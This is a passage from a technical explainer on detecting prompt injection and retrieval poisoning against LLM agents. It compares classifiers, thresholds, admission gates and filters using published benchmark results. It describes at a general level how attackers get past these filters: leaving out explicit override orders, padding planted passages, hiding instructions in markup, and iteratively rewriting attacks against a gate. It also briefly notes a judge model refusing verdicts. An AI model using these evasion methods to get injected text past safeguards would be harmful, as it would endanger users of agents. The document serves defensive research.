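Windows of the same document resemble each other, so false alarms tend to cluster in a few documents and the true rise in false positives is probably smaller. But a threshold that works for short messages can still be useless for long web pages. To keep false positives at 1% for the 13-window email, the developer would need a rate of about 0.08% per window. A better approach is to choose the threshold by testing on whole documents of the lengths the agent reads.

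The choice of threshold also depends on how much trouble a false alarm causes. Zhang and colleagues set theirs for a 1% false-positive rate, but suggest that 5% or even 10% could be acceptable in a system that recovers smoothly from blocked pages, and would catch many more attacks. A threshold chosen on one dataset may not work as well on another. The retrained version of Prompt Guard 2 uses a threshold of 0.9808, which keeps false positives at or below 2% on its developer's own data, but the rate may be higher on other data, according to its documentation.

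### Phrase lists

The simplest classifier is a list of phrases or patterns that often occur in attacks. It takes text of any length, returns whether it matched, and uses almost no compute. Its errors are easy to understand because anyone can see which phrase matched.

Phrase matching also raises frequent false alarms. More than half of the matches in Khodayari and colleagues' search of the web archive were harmless. GitHub Next considered regular expressions (patterns that match many variants of a phrase) for a first check in Canary, but found them too brittle and too prone to false alarms. An attacker can also avoid a match by translating or rewording the instruction.

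### Small encoders

An encoder is a language model that turns text into a numerical representation but doesn't generate text. Developers can train one on labelled examples to output the probability that a text is an attack. Prompt Guard 2 comes in two sizes, with 86 million and 22 million parameters, which is thousands of times smaller than the models behind most agents. The larger one builds on a multilingual encoder from Microsoft. Groq, a company that hosts the model, says on its page *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M* that the model's way of splitting text into tokens is designed to resist manipulation. Groq charges $0.04 per million tokens, so a dollar covers about 3,800 scans of the 5,000-token email.

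Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 22M* gives results on a private test set, separate from the training data:

| Model | AUROC, English | Attacks caught at 1% false positives, English | AUROC, several languages | Time per 512 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 1 | 0.987 | 21.2% | 0.983 | 92 ms |
| Prompt Guard 2, 86M | 0.998 | 97.5% | 0.995 | 92 ms |
| Prompt Guard 2, 22M | 0.995 | 88.7% | 0.942 | 19 ms |

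Despite its high AUROC, the first version missed nearly four in five attacks at a usable threshold. Meta attributes the later version's improvement to a new loss function, the measure of error that training reduces.

Outside tests have produced much less consistent figures. Mozilla.ai's documentation page *Prompt Guard* reports that Prompt Guard 2 caught 97% of the attacks in Gandalf, a collection of attempts to get a chatbot to reveal a password. On a set of injections from the company deepset, its F1 score was only 0.24 out of 1. F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of flags that are correct. If the classifier raised no false alarms on that set, it caught about 13% of the attacks.

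*RAISED* (Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues, 2026) tested Prompt Guard 2 in front of an agent based on Nvidia's Nemotron model, using a benchmark with two versions of the same attacks. When each attack opened with an explicit order to disregard earlier instructions, the classifier cut the attack success rate from 33.7% to 0.2%. Without that order, the rate fell only from 26.7% to 24.7%. Prompt Guard 2 probably recognises open attempts to override a model's instructions and not much else. An attacker could therefore get past it by leaving out the order, which raised the success rate by only seven percentage points when there was no filter.

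On AgentDojo, with an agent based on Google's Gemma model, Prompt Guard 2 lowered attack success from 39.5% to 16.1%. But it also lowered the share of users' tasks the agent completed while under attack, from 64.0% to 42.9%. Blocking a tool result removes the information the user needed along with the injection, so a filter's effect depends a good deal on what the agent gets in place of the blocked text.

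### Language models as judges

A general-purpose language model can act as the classifier without special training. PromptArmor, for example, uses a system prompt that asks a language model whether a text contains a malicious instruction, and the model returns a short verdict. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models work similarly but accept a written policy from the developer, so the same model can check email for injections and product listings for something else.

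An LLM judge can recognise a polite or translated instruction that matches no known phrase. However, it costs far more to run than an encoder and doesn't always return a score that a developer can use to set a threshold. It is also the design most vulnerable to text aimed at the classifier itself.

Known-answer detection uses that exposure as its signal. The developer instructs a language model to repeat a secret word and ignore the text that follows. If the text contains an effective injection, the model follows it and omits the secret word. This model is expendable because it has no tools and the system discards its answer after checking for the word. DataSentinel refines this method by training the expendable model on injections optimised to avoid detection, so that it is more easily diverted than an ordinary model.

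The method doesn't need a definition of an attack, because it tests whether the text stops a model from repeating a secret word. It can't detect a page that states a false account number as fact, since the model would still repeat the word. An attacker can also try to write an injection that leaves the model repeating the word, or one that works on the agent but not on the model used for the test.

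Canary likewise puts expendable models in front of the agent, but relies on their verdicts. Three models from different companies each read the text and vote, and the majority decides. If each model independently missed 10% of attacks, the majority would miss 2.8%. In practice their mistakes overlap, and GitHub Next plans to track the failures they share.

GitHub Next tested several set-ups on 295 harmful and 295 harmless inputs in June 2026. Claude Opus 4.8 alone missed three harmful inputs and flagged no harmless ones. The best group of three cheaper models missed four and also flagged no harmless ones, so the difference is too small to be meaningful. The group used about 1.7 times as many tokens as Opus but cost less than half as much under GitHub's billing rates at the time. An even cheaper group also missed four harmful inputs, but it flagged three harmless ones.

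These error rates, all around 1%, may understate how often the group misses prompt injections, because only 95 of the harmful inputs were injections and 200 were malicious software packages. If all four misses were injections, the group missed about 4% of them. The harmless conversations were also copies of the hostile ones with the injected text removed, which makes them easier to recognize as harmless than a mailbox full of legitimate instructions.

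### BrowseSafe and its benchmark

Web pages are a harder test because they are long and full of markup that looks suspicious. Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark of 14,719 pages, starting from samples of what a commercial browsing agent had read. They took anonymised text from real sites, wrapped it in new HTML, and added harmless distractors, such as comments and hidden fields, that resemble the places where attackers put instructions. In the hostile pages, they either hid an instruction in the markup or had a language model rewrite part of the visible text to include one.

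They then trained their own classifier, also called BrowseSafe, on 11,039 of the pages. It started from a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, of which only 3 billion are active for each token, which keeps it fast. They compared it with existing models on the remaining 3,680 pages. (The false-positive rates in the table follow from the accuracy figures they published.)

| Classifier | Output | Attacks caught | Harmless pages flagged | Typical delay |
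|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2, 86M | Score | 22% | 0.4% | 0.2 s |
| GPT-5, low reasoning | Verdict | 79% | 6% | About 2 s |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, long reasoning | Verdict | 80% | 6% | 23–36 s |
| BrowseSafe | Score | 84% | 2% | Under 1 s |

Prompt Guard 2 caught 22% of the attacks here, compared with 97.5% in Meta's own test. The two tests use different attacks, and many of those here avoid the overt language that the classifier recognises. Length may also explain some of the gap, since the pages ran to as many as 80,000 tokens and the model can process only 512 at once. Among the gpt-oss-safeguard models, the larger one did not catch more attacks. The version with 20 billion parameters caught 66%, and the one with 120 billion caught 59%.

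Sonnet 4.5 declined to give a verdict on up to 669 of the 3,680 pages. The researchers counted each refusal as a flag, which is the cautious choice, but these flags include no explanation for developers who want one.

BrowseSafe had an advantage because it had trained on pages produced by the same process as the test pages. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that most of the other models would do as well or better after the same training. They also retrained BrowseSafe with parts of the data left out. Its F1 score was 0.905 on the standard split and 0.935 on websites it had never seen. It fell to 0.863 on new types of attack and to 0.788 when attackers placed the text in parts of the page that the training data hadn't covered. Attackers can choose where to place the text, so 0.788 may be the best guide to performance against someone who has studied the filter.

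More than 20 classifiers averaged a balanced accuracy of 84.9% on explicit commands, 77.1% on commands phrased as standard procedure, and 74.6% on commands disguised as ordinary content. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of attacks caught and the share of harmless pages cleared, so guessing scores 50%. The hardest type of attack was text in languages other than English, at 76.0%.

### Cheap first stages

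Running a slow classifier, such as a language model, on every message can be expensive when an agent reads constantly. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, each connected agent checks for new posts every 30 minutes by default, according to The Decoder's *Moltbook, the 'thriving' social network for AI agents*. Nearly all the messages the classifier checked would be harmless.

A first stage that uses little compute can clear most messages. For example, an embedding prefilter compares each message's vector with those of known attacks and sends only the closer matches to a judge that uses more compute. Suppose 100 of 100,000 messages are attacks, and the prefilter passes on 90% of the attacks and 5% of the harmless messages. The judge then reads only 5,085 messages. If it catches 95% of the attacks it sees, the two stages together catch 85.5%. Improving the judge can't recover the ten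 attacks that the prefilter cleared, so developers need to measure the first stage's misses separately.

The first check planned for Canary blocks obvious attacks early and sends everything else to the three models. It can't cause extra misses, but it saves little work when most inputs are harmless, because all three models still have to read each harmless input. BrowseSafe proposes using a fast classifier to decide the clear cases and a slower reasoning model to handle those near the threshold.

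The Decoder reports that Stav Cohen and Joao Donato of the security company Zenity Labs posted links on Moltbook to a site they controlled, and more than 1,000 different agent addresses visited it within a week. In laboratory tests, agents largely ignored simple injections but responded to posts written as stories or reports, especially those that ended in an open question and used terms from the agents' own settings. A first-stage filter that looks for similarity to known injections would probably let many of these posts through.

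### Harmless text that looks like an attack

Some legitimate instructions are worded much like attacks. A supplier's email may ask the reader to disregard the previous invoice, and if the classifier blocks that email, the assistant may report the wrong total. Some instructions are meant for whoever is carrying out the task. Dhouib and colleagues give the example of a tool result that asks for a code sent to the user's inbox, which an agent must follow to finish an authorised job.

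A classifier over-flags when it treats harmless text as hostile. In BrowseSafe's benchmark, Claude Haiku 4.5 caught 87% of the attacks, more than any other model tested, but it also flagged about 27% of the harmless pages. Even if the rate for ordinary email were only a third of that, an assistant would lose about one in every dozen legitimate emails.

Letting the judge reason before it answers often reduced false positives. Sonnet 4.5's false-positive rate fell from 26% to about 6%, and GPT-5 mini's fell from 27% to 4%, but Haiku 4.5's stayed at about 27% however long it reasoned.

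Distractors also lowered the average balanced accuracy of the 20-odd classifiers, from 90.2% on pages without distractors to 81.2% on pages with three. Adding more made little further difference. Balanced accuracy reflects missed attacks as well as false alarms, but Zhang and colleagues conclude that many classifiers mistake the structure of a complicated page for an attack. When they trained their own model without harmless examples that resemble attacks, it tended to memorise the vocabulary of attacks.

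Prompt Guard 2, by contrast, rarely interferes with legitimate work. On NotInject, a set of harmless prompts containing words typical of attacks, Mozilla.ai measured a false-positive rate of 3.2%. Dhouib and colleagues found that adding the classifier to the Gemma agent did not change its scores on five tests of ordinary tool use. But it misses most of the rewritten attacks because it rarely flags anything less explicit than an open attempt to override the agent's instructions.

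Text about attacks can also cause false positives. If a colleague in IT sends a warning that quotes an injected instruction, a phrase list will match the quotation. Canary's policy for prompt injection tries to prevent this by defining the harm as an attempt to manipulate the analysis, so an alarming subject alone is not enough for a flag. The model must then tell a quoted instruction from an active one, which is easy in a security newsletter and much harder in a forwarded email.

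## How relevance and safety scores are combined into one admission decision

The invoice assistant's filter gives each page or email a relevance score, and its safety classifier gives it a risk score. The admission gate has to combine the two scores into one decision to admit or reject the content, and a poor rule for combining them can lead to bad decisions even when the classifier is good.

### Weighted sums and vetoes

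Suppose both scores run from 0 to 1. A gate that uses a weighted sum might compute

score = 0.6 × relevance + 0.4 × (1 − risk)

and admit anything that scores at least 0.6. A gate that uses a veto first rejects everything with a risk of 0.5 or more, and then ranks what is left by relevance. Three invented items show the difference:

| Item | Relevance | Risk | Sum | Weighted sum | Veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
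| Page about the supplier with a hidden command | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.65 | Admits | Rejects |
| Harmless trade directory | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.59 | Rejects | Leaves to the relevance ranking |
| Supplier's email asking the reader to disregard an earlier invoice | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.75 | Admits | Rejects |

The weighted sum admits the attack even though the classifier gave it a high risk score. Rearranging the formula shows why. An item gets in whenever

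risk ≤ 1.5 × relevance − 0.5

At a relevance of 0.5, the gate admits items with a risk of up to 0.25. At 0.95 the limit rises to 0.925, and at 1 the gate admits an item whatever its risk score. Attackers have a lot of control over relevance, so they can use it to offset a high risk score.

Changing the weights causes a different error. With weights of 0.3 on relevance and 0.7 on safety, the attack scores only 0.43, but a harmless page unrelated to the query can score up to 0.7 and be admitted.

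The veto rejects both the attack and the supplier's email, however relevant they are, so its usefulness depends on how often the classifier gives harmless text a high risk score. Multiplying relevance by (1 − risk) is a compromise. An item with a risk of 0.8 cannot score above 0.2, while the email still scores 0.43.

Some published defences use weighted sums. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) scores each retrieved document as 0.45 × provenance + 0.35 × consistency + 0.20 × relevance and drops those below 0.35. Provenance is 1.0 for curated sources and 0.1 for sources tagged as poisoned. Consistency measures how much a document's words overlap with those of the other retrieved documents. A document from a poisoned source gets only 0.045 from provenance, but a consistency of 0.5 and a relevance of 0.7 would raise its total to 0.36, above the threshold. Planted pages that repeat one another would also raise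 each other's consistency.

*Trustworthy RAG* (2026) scores finished answers with an index that has a similar problem. Even when poisoning is certain, the index drops by only 0.25, so an answer with full marks on the other two components still scores 0.75, well above the cut-off of 0.5. The paper acknowledges that a purely linear index fails under heavy contamination and adds a non-linear correction.

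Karunanidhi (2026), in *Utility Under Attack*, measured the effect in a released product, a memory system for LLM agents. Each stored memory has a trust value that depends on how it arrived: 0.7 for the user's own conversations and 0 for web pages and other untrusted channels. The system ranks memories by a weighted sum that includes similarity to the question, with weight w_s, and trust, with weight w_t. If the other terms are equal, an untrusted memory outranks a trusted one whenever its lead in similarity exceeds

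0.7 × w_t / w_s

With the product's default weights of 0.15 for trust and 0.60 for similarity, this margin is 0.175. Karunanidhi planted 360 false statements that reused the wording of likely questions, giving them a lead of 0.32 over the true memories. Accuracy on 120 questions fell from 85% to 30%. With the trust weighting on, accuracy was 31.7%, which is no measurable improvement.

Raising the trust weight to 0.35 and lowering the similarity weight to 0.45 widened the margin to 0.544, and accuracy recovered to 47.5%. But the sum then worked almost like a ban on untrusted channels. In another collection, which had no false statements, the memories with the answers had come through an untrusted channel, and accuracy dropped from 85.8% to 4.2%. The higher trust weight also did not fully stop the attack, since false statements still made up 8.8% of what the agent read, down from 20%.

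Karunanidhi concludes that no weight would work where similarities are spread as they were in this study. That claim rests mainly on the formula, because the tests covered only two settings. Karunanidhi suggests instead limiting how much of the context window untrusted content may take up, but has not built this.

The drop to 4.2% also shows a risk of using vetoes. A veto discards everything that triggers its signal, and plenty of harmless text comes through untrusted channels, so the signal needs to be one that harmless text rarely triggers.

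### SearchInject's joint risk score

The admission rule in *SearchInject* is a veto, but relevance enters into the risk score behind it. The score has five inputs:

| Input | What it measures |
|---|---|
| r | Relevance, as the search engine scored it |
| a | Signs of search abuse, such as query words packed into the title, repetition, copied text and suspicious markup |
| i | How much the page's short word and character sequences resemble injected instructions |
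| a × r | Search abuse, scaled by relevance |
| i × r | Instruction likeness, scaled by relevance |

A logistic function turns them into a number between 0 and 1:

s = σ(b + β₁r + β₂a + β₃i + β₄ar + β₅ir), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The last two inputs are interaction terms, which let the weight of one signal depend on another. For example, the total weight on i is β₃ + β₅r. If β₅ is positive, the same instruction-like wording raises the risk more on a page that matches the query closely. That would be the opposite of the weighted sum, where a close match offsets the risk, but it would make sense because an attack page has to match the query before anyone reads it. The researchers have not released the fitted weights, so the direction of the effect is unknown.

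The threshold was chosen on a separate set of queries to catch the most attack pages while rejecting at most 0.5% of harmless candidates. The chosen value, 0.973853, caught 80.4% of the attack pages and rejected 0.498% of the harmless candidates.

The gate then goes down the search engine's list of 100 candidates, skips every page that scores above the threshold, and stops when it has accepted ten. In this process, called refill, the next acceptable page replaces a rejected one. The accepted pages keep their original order.

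The test used 300 queries from SciFact, a collection of scientific abstracts, with four kinds of attack page per query. One of the three search methods was latent semantic analysis (LSA), an older method that compares meanings by looking at which words tend to occur together.

| Search method | Exposure without the gate | Exposure with the gate | Harmless candidates rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 94.1% | 15.8% | 0.59% |
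| BM25 and LSA | 91.6% | 15.1% | 0.62% |
| LSA | 84.5% | 13.8% | 0.65% |

Exposure fell by about 83% with each of the three methods. Ranking quality on clean queries hardly changed, with nDCG (where 1 is perfect) falling by at most 0.0018. However, the gate exceeded its 0.5% limit on these new queries with every method.

Simpler policies did worse on one side or the other. These are averages over the three search methods:

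| Policy | Exposure | Change in nDCG on clean queries |
|---|---|---|
| Search-abuse signals only | 14.4% | −0.111 |
| Instruction signals only | 41.7% | −0.007 |
| Joint score | 14.9% | −0.001 |

The abuse signals kept out as many attacks as the joint score did, but they reduced ranking quality by nearly a quarter because good pages also have the query's words in their titles and repeat them in the text.

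Sung, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*, found the same problem with a simpler rule that rejects any page containing too many of the query's words. With the limit at 95% of the words, weighted by rarity, the rule removed every planted page that repeated the full query. On SciFact, ranking quality fell only from 0.465 to 0.440. On NFCorpus, a medical collection whose queries have two or three usable words on average, it fell from 0.267 to 0.134, presumably because a good page on a two-word query usually contains both words. Attackers could also evade the rule by using fewer of the query's words. Planted pages with only four still reached the top ten for 78% of SciFact queries.

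*SearchInject* also tested a penalty that moves risky pages down the ranking instead of removing them. With the combined search method, exposure dropped to 8.3%, but nDCG fell by 0.062. With BM25, exposure stayed at 87.8%. A penalty works only if it is larger than the page's lead over competing pages, and that lead varies between search methods. The veto gave nearly the same exposure with all three search methods.

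It is unclear how much the interaction terms contribute, because the researchers never fitted a model with only r, a and i, and the three policies they compared rejected harmless pages at different rates. The joint score might do just as well without the interaction terms.

The drop in exposure was also shown only for kinds of attack page that appeared in the training data, though the test used new queries and new kinds of instruction. No page was written specifically to get past the gate. Even so, instructions phrased as questions about sentiment still reached the top ten half the time with the combined search method.

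A follow-up experiment gave 104 of the attacks to two small language models, Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini. The gate removed the hostile page in 83 cases. But the researchers could not confirm any successful attacks even without the gate, so the experiment could not show whether the gate makes attacks less likely to succeed.

### What a threshold means

The cost of each kind of mistake can suggest a threshold. Let p be the probability that an item is hostile, H the harm from admitting a hostile item, and C the cost of rejecting a harmless one. Admitting the item costs p × H on average, and rejecting it costs (1 − p) × C. Rejecting is better when

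p > 1 / (1 + H/C)

If the bookkeeper's firm would rather lose 19 harmless pages than admit one hostile page, the gate should reject any page with more than a 5% probability of being hostile.

This works only if the risk score is a real probability. If it were, a threshold of 0.97 would mean that losing a harmless page is 37 times worse than admitting an attack, which no developer would choose. The training for *SearchInject* gave attacks and harmless pages equal weight, as if they were equally common. If only one page in 1,000 is an attack and the score is otherwise accurate, a score of 0.97 means the page has about a 3.6% chance of being an attack.

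Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, built a filter with a threshold based on this formula and found that the scores were the weak point. On a medical collection, the filter at first missed none of the planted passages. They then padded the planted passages with shuffled words to match the length of the genuine ones. The AUROC was still 0.953, but the filter missed 98.6% of the planted passages because they now scored below the threshold.

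Resetting the threshold to flag 5% of the genuine passages would have cut the misses to 32.1%. A developer who checked only the AUROC would not have known that the threshold needed changing. Kumar and Sahaym found that 12 of the 21 published evaluations of such defences they examined give no false-positive rate at the threshold the defence uses.

### A gate that asks three questions

A decision model takes a text and a question with a fixed set of answers, and returns a score for each answer without writing anything. Ghadamyari and Habibi (2026), in *Decision Models as Retrieval Gates Against Injection and Pollution*, used one with 4 billion parameters, Kev-4B, to screen retrieved passages. It answers three questions about each passage:

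1. Does it instruct an AI?
2. Is it filler, or built to mislead?
3. Is it relevant to the query?

Either of the first two answers can exclude a passage on its own. In the main set-up, the gate drops a passage if the first answer's score exceeds 0.5 or the second's exceeds 0.95. If the first score is between 0.35 and 0.5, the passage stays, but the answering model has to give a citation for every sentence. The third answer doesn't affect the decision. The researchers reserved it for later work on ranking and used BM25 to score relevance.

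The test used 1,000 forum-style pages built from Reddit threads, each with an added instruction that was either visible or hidden in one of several places in the HTML. The search returned the attack page for 986 of the 1,000 queries. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model then wrote the answers. The published mitigations in the table are removing hidden elements, normalising unusual characters, and asking for citations.

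| Defence | Attack success rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Only a warning in the prompt | 27.9% | – |
| Published mitigations | 13.6% | – |
| Kev gate alone | 16.8% | 2.2% |
| Mitigations and Kev gate | 5.7% | 2.2% |
| Mitigations and Kev gate, threshold 0.35 | 2.9% | 27.4% |
| Mitigations and 70B Llama as judge | 0.4% | 18.3% |

The gate on its own did slightly worse than the mitigations, but the two catch different attacks. Removing hidden elements stopped nearly every instruction placed in them but had no effect on visible ones, which still succeeded 42% of the time. Adding the gate cut that rate to 25%.

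Normalisation, one of the mitigations, helped the attacker. Instructions broken up by invisible characters succeeded on only 1 of 109 pages without a defence, because the model couldn't read them. After normalisation removed those characters, the instructions succeeded on 35 of the 109.

The 2.2% false-positive rate (4 of 186 pages) comes from a deliberately hard test using harmless pages that contain instructions for human readers. That result is compatible with a true rate from 0.6% to 5.4%, and the pages came from only eight templates. On clean queries, about the same share of answers addressed the question with the gate (86.2%) as without it (85.6%).

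Two large language models ranked the attacks better than Kev. The 70-billion-parameter Llama had an AUROC of 0.992 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had 0.998, compared with 0.938 for Kev. They cost about $0.15 per 1,000 passages, ten times as much as Kev, and took 0.65 to 1.15 seconds per passage, compared with 0.076 for Kev. A smaller language model was not a good alternative, because the 8-billion-parameter Llama had an AUROC of only 0.73.

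The large judges were also hard to adjust. At least 95% of their scores were exactly 0 or 1, so moving the threshold changes very little, and a developer who finds an 18.3% false positive rate too high can't lower it much. Ghadamyari and Habibi take this as a reason to prefer the decision model, which is fair for a developer who needs few false positives. But at the stricter threshold of 0.35, Kev did worse than the 70-billion-parameter judge on both attack success and false positives, and its only advantages were cost and speed.

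The researchers also tested an attacker who could see the gate's scores. A language model rewrote the instruction on 200 attack pages up to eight times, seeing Kev's score and the system's answer after each attempt. Every page eventually scored below 0.35, but the attack succeeded on only 3.5% of them, compared with 6.5% for the original instructions. Rewriting the text to look less like an instruction to an AI also made the answering model less likely to follow it.

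This is encouraging, but the answering model was small. A 70-billion-parameter model followed the original instructions about twice as often, and it might also respond to subtler wording. With the mitigations in place, the rewritten instructions succeeded on 13 pages (6.5%) without the gate and 7 pages (3.5%) with it. The gate's first question can't explain the difference, because every page with rewritten instructions passed it. The second question may have caught a few, or the difference may be chance.

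### Filtering before the top ten

Ghadamyari and Habibi ran a second test to find where in the pipeline the gate should go. For each of 200 queries, the pool held ten genuine passages and 20 clickbait documents that a language model wrote. BM25 ranked the pool, and a model answered from the top ten. Here the gate used only its second question, with a threshold of 0.5.

| Position of the gate | Fake share of what the model read | Accuracy |
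|---|---|---|
| No gate | 92% | 28% |
| After the top ten, without refill | 2.5% | 23% |
| On the whole pool, before the top ten | 0.5% | 83% |

With no fake documents in the pool, accuracy was 84%. The gate detected fakes about equally well whether it ran before or after BM25 selected the top ten. But when 92% of the top ten are fake, filtering after selection leaves an average of 0.8 documents per query, and the genuine passages that BM25 ranked lower are not added back. Filtering the whole pool first leaves nearly all ten genuine passages to fill the top ten.

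Both gate positions do well on exposure, but in the weaker one the planted pages crowd out genuine pages before the gate removes them, so the attacker still gets much of what they want. Measuring exposure alone would miss this.

Filtering the whole pool took 30 calls to the gate for each query instead of ten. A real search may have thousands of candidates, but a gate that judges each page separately doesn't need to check them all. It can work down the ranking and stop once it has accepted ten pages, as in *SearchInject*, and these will be the same ten it would get by filtering the whole pool. This takes about ten calls when the gate rejects 1% of pages, and many more only when it rejects a large share.

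Refill can run out of candidates. With the word-overlap limit at 95%, Sung and colleagues went through 50 candidates and still had fewer than ten pages for 3.4% to 4.0% of NFCorpus queries. Refill may also bring in pages that barely match if the ranking contains little of value, so the gate still needs a minimum relevance score.

Checking more candidates to replace rejected pages gives an attacker with many pages more chances to get one admitted. Suppose the gate misses 5% of hostile pages, and 50 of the first 100 candidates are hostile. If the gate checks only the top ten and all of them are hostile, it admits 0.5 hostile pages on average. If it has to check all 100 to find enough harmless pages, it admits an average of 2.5.

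### How many flags are real

When attacks are rare, most flags are false alarms, as in the earlier example of 10 hostile emails in 10,000. If π is the share of items that are attacks, t the true-positive rate and f the false-positive rate, Bayes' theorem gives the share of flags that are real:

P(attack | flag) = πt / ( πt + (1 − π)f )

If one in 1,000 items is an attack, and a filter catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of safe items, the share of flagged items that are attacks is 0.00095 / (0.00095 + 0.00999), or about 9%. Perfect detection would barely change that share, but cutting false positives to 0.1% would raise it to 49%.

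*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) makes this argument about software that looks for break-ins to computer networks. In its example, 20 of a million daily log records come from intruders. Even a detector that catches all 20 needs a false-positive rate of one in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. If it catches only 70% of them at that false-positive rate, 58% of its alarms are still real. Axelsson expected that security staff who saw mostly false alarms would soon ignore every alarm.

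Prompt injection detectors can also raise mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) trained two detectors that had F1 scores of about 0.98 on a test in which about half the items were attacks. If there were 999 harmless items for each attack, only 7.0% of the items flagged by one detector and 3.8% of those flagged by the other would be attacks.

The share of attacks also depends on where the gate sits. In Sung and colleagues' experiments, five planted pages made up 0.1% of the SciFact collection but took five of the top ten places for the query they targeted. For almost every other query, the top ten contains no attack, so any flag is false. Several flags in one set of results are therefore much stronger evidence of an attack than a single flag, unless the pages are copies of the same harmless text.

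False flags also add up over a session, as they do over the windows of a long document. If the invoice assistant reads 200 harmless items, and each has an independent 1% chance of being flagged, the chance of at least one false flag is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or 87%. At the 0.5% limit in *SearchInject*, it would be 63%. Keeping that chance to 5% would require a false-positive rate of about one in 3,900.

Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, measured this effect on 97 AgentDojo tasks, using tool results that contained no attacks. One detector flagged 3.5% of the results, which affected 12.4% of the tasks. Another flagged 29.5% of the results, including a simple confirmation that a password had changed, which affected 59.8% of the tasks. With about 3.5 results per task, independent errors would have affected 12% of the tasks for the first detector and 71% for the second, so the second detector's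 false flags were somewhat concentrated in certain tasks.

Two of the detectors flagged none of the 339 results, but a sample of this size can't rule out a false-positive rate of 0.9%. At that rate, a session of 200 items would have an 83% chance of at least one false flag.

In a web search, a false positive usually does little harm, because refill replaces the rejected page with another. No other email can replace a supplier's invoice, so an email gate needs either far fewer false positives or a milder response than rejection.

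## What happens to text that a classifier flags

A classifier might flag a supplier's email because it contains a request to disregard last month's invoice. The system can then withhold the whole email from the assistant, delete the sentence that caused the flag, pass the email on with a warning, or pass it on unchanged and check what the assistant does next. If the flag is a false alarm, withholding the email means the bookkeeper misses an invoice. A warning would do almost no harm in that case, but it leaves hostile text in the context window when the flag is correct.

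### Withholding the whole item

In tests published in October 2026, Dhouib and colleagues had the Prompt Guard 2 classifier score each new tool result separately. The system replaced every flagged result with a one-line notice that it had omitted the data because of a prompt injection, and the agent continued the task. The table shows the effect on three agents under attack. The AgentDyn benchmark has longer tasks than AgentDojo, and some of its third-party instructions are legitimate.

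| Agent and benchmark | Attack success, without and with the filter | User tasks completed, without and with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, AgentDojo | 39.5% → 16.1% | 64.0% → 42.9% |
| Nemotron, AgentDojo | 11.7% → 5.7% | 39.9% → 35.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, AgentDojo | 5.8% → 2.7% | 80.0% → 58.6% |
| Gemma, AgentDyn | 53.4% → 37.9% | 55.5% → 34.1% |
| Nemotron, AgentDyn | 17.6% → 12.8% | 19.6% → 15.7% |
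| Qwen3.8-27B, AgentDyn | 4.2% → 3.3% | 64.8% → 47.7% |

The filter hardly changed how many tasks the agents completed when there was no attack, so most of these losses came from the filter withholding useful information along with the attacks.

Withholding flagged text is a poor tradeoff for an agent that already resists most attacks. On AgentDojo, it reduced task completion by 21 percentage points for both Gemma and Qwen, but it reduced attack success by 23 points for Gemma and only 3 for Qwen.

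*Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports an even worse trade-off with GPT-4o. Without a defence, AgentDojo attacks that told the model to ignore its previous instructions succeeded in only 3.2% of cases. Prompt Guard 2 cut that to 0.2%, but task completion fell from 72.3% to 29.5%. When the attacks used plainly worded instructions, which the classifier rarely recognises, task completion stayed at about 73%.

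An attacker can also use the filter to disrupt work. Anyone who can add a comment to a shared order sheet could hide the whole sheet from the assistant by writing something the classifier is sure to flag. If the assistant never did what the comment asked, this wouldn't count toward the attack success rate, but the bookkeeper would still get an incomplete summary.

### Removing only the hostile text

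DataFilter tries to remove injected instructions while keeping the rest of the document. It passes every tool result, not just those a classifier flags, through a small language model that writes out a cleaned copy. The model, a retrained Llama 3.1 8B, receives both the user's instruction and the untrusted text.

The training data came from Alpaca, a public collection of instructions and answers. Wang and colleagues took the 19,000 examples that pair an instruction with a text to work on. They kept an unaltered copy of each and made three attacked versions by inserting material from another example. One version contained a bare instruction, another added an order to ignore what came before, and another began with a fake answer that made the user's task seem finished. If u is the user's instruction, x the text as received, and x_clean the text without the injection, training minimises

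L(θ) = −log p_θ( x_clean | u, x )

This rewards the model for giving a high probability to an exact copy of the legitimate text. The unaltered examples teach it to leave harmless text alone. The researchers put the injection at the start of 20% of the attacked examples, at the end of another 20%, and at a random point in the rest, so that the model would not learn to check only one place.

Early versions sometimes deleted an injection and then invented a continuation instead of copying the remaining text. To discourage this, the researchers shortened or removed the legitimate text in 35% of the attacked examples, so the correct output often ended abruptly. Still, any filter that rewrites a document could change a digit in an account number. One version of PromptArmor avoids that risk by prompting GPT-4.1 to quote the injection and then deleting the matching text.

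The user's instruction helps the filter decide which commands to keep. An email in AgentDojo contains a to-do list for the week, and nearly every line of such a list is a command. A version of DataFilter trained without the user's instruction stopped every attack on AgentDojo, but only by deleting anything that looked like an instruction, including harmless lines.

The finished filter did much better than withholding. These results are for GPT-4o on AgentDojo, with attacks presented as an important message to deal with before the user's task:

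| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed, under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 46.7% | 42.2% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 71.1% | 35.7% | 25.9% |
| PromptArmor with GPT-4.1 | 72.2% | 67.1% | 2.5% |
| DataFilter | 79.4% | 72.5% | 0.2% |

Here agents lost about ten points with Prompt Guard 2 even without an attack, but Dhouib and colleagues saw no such loss with their agents. The two teams may have handled flagged results differently. DataFilter added less than $0.0005 and 0.6 seconds per task, as estimated from published prices and speeds.

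The researchers also tried attacks aimed at the filter itself. Hand-written attacks succeeded in at most 1% of cases. The researchers then had a powerful language model, given information about the defence, repeatedly revise the attack. This succeeded in 83% of cases against DataFilter, compared with 93% against PromptArmor, 94% against Prompt Guard 2 and 100% with no defence.

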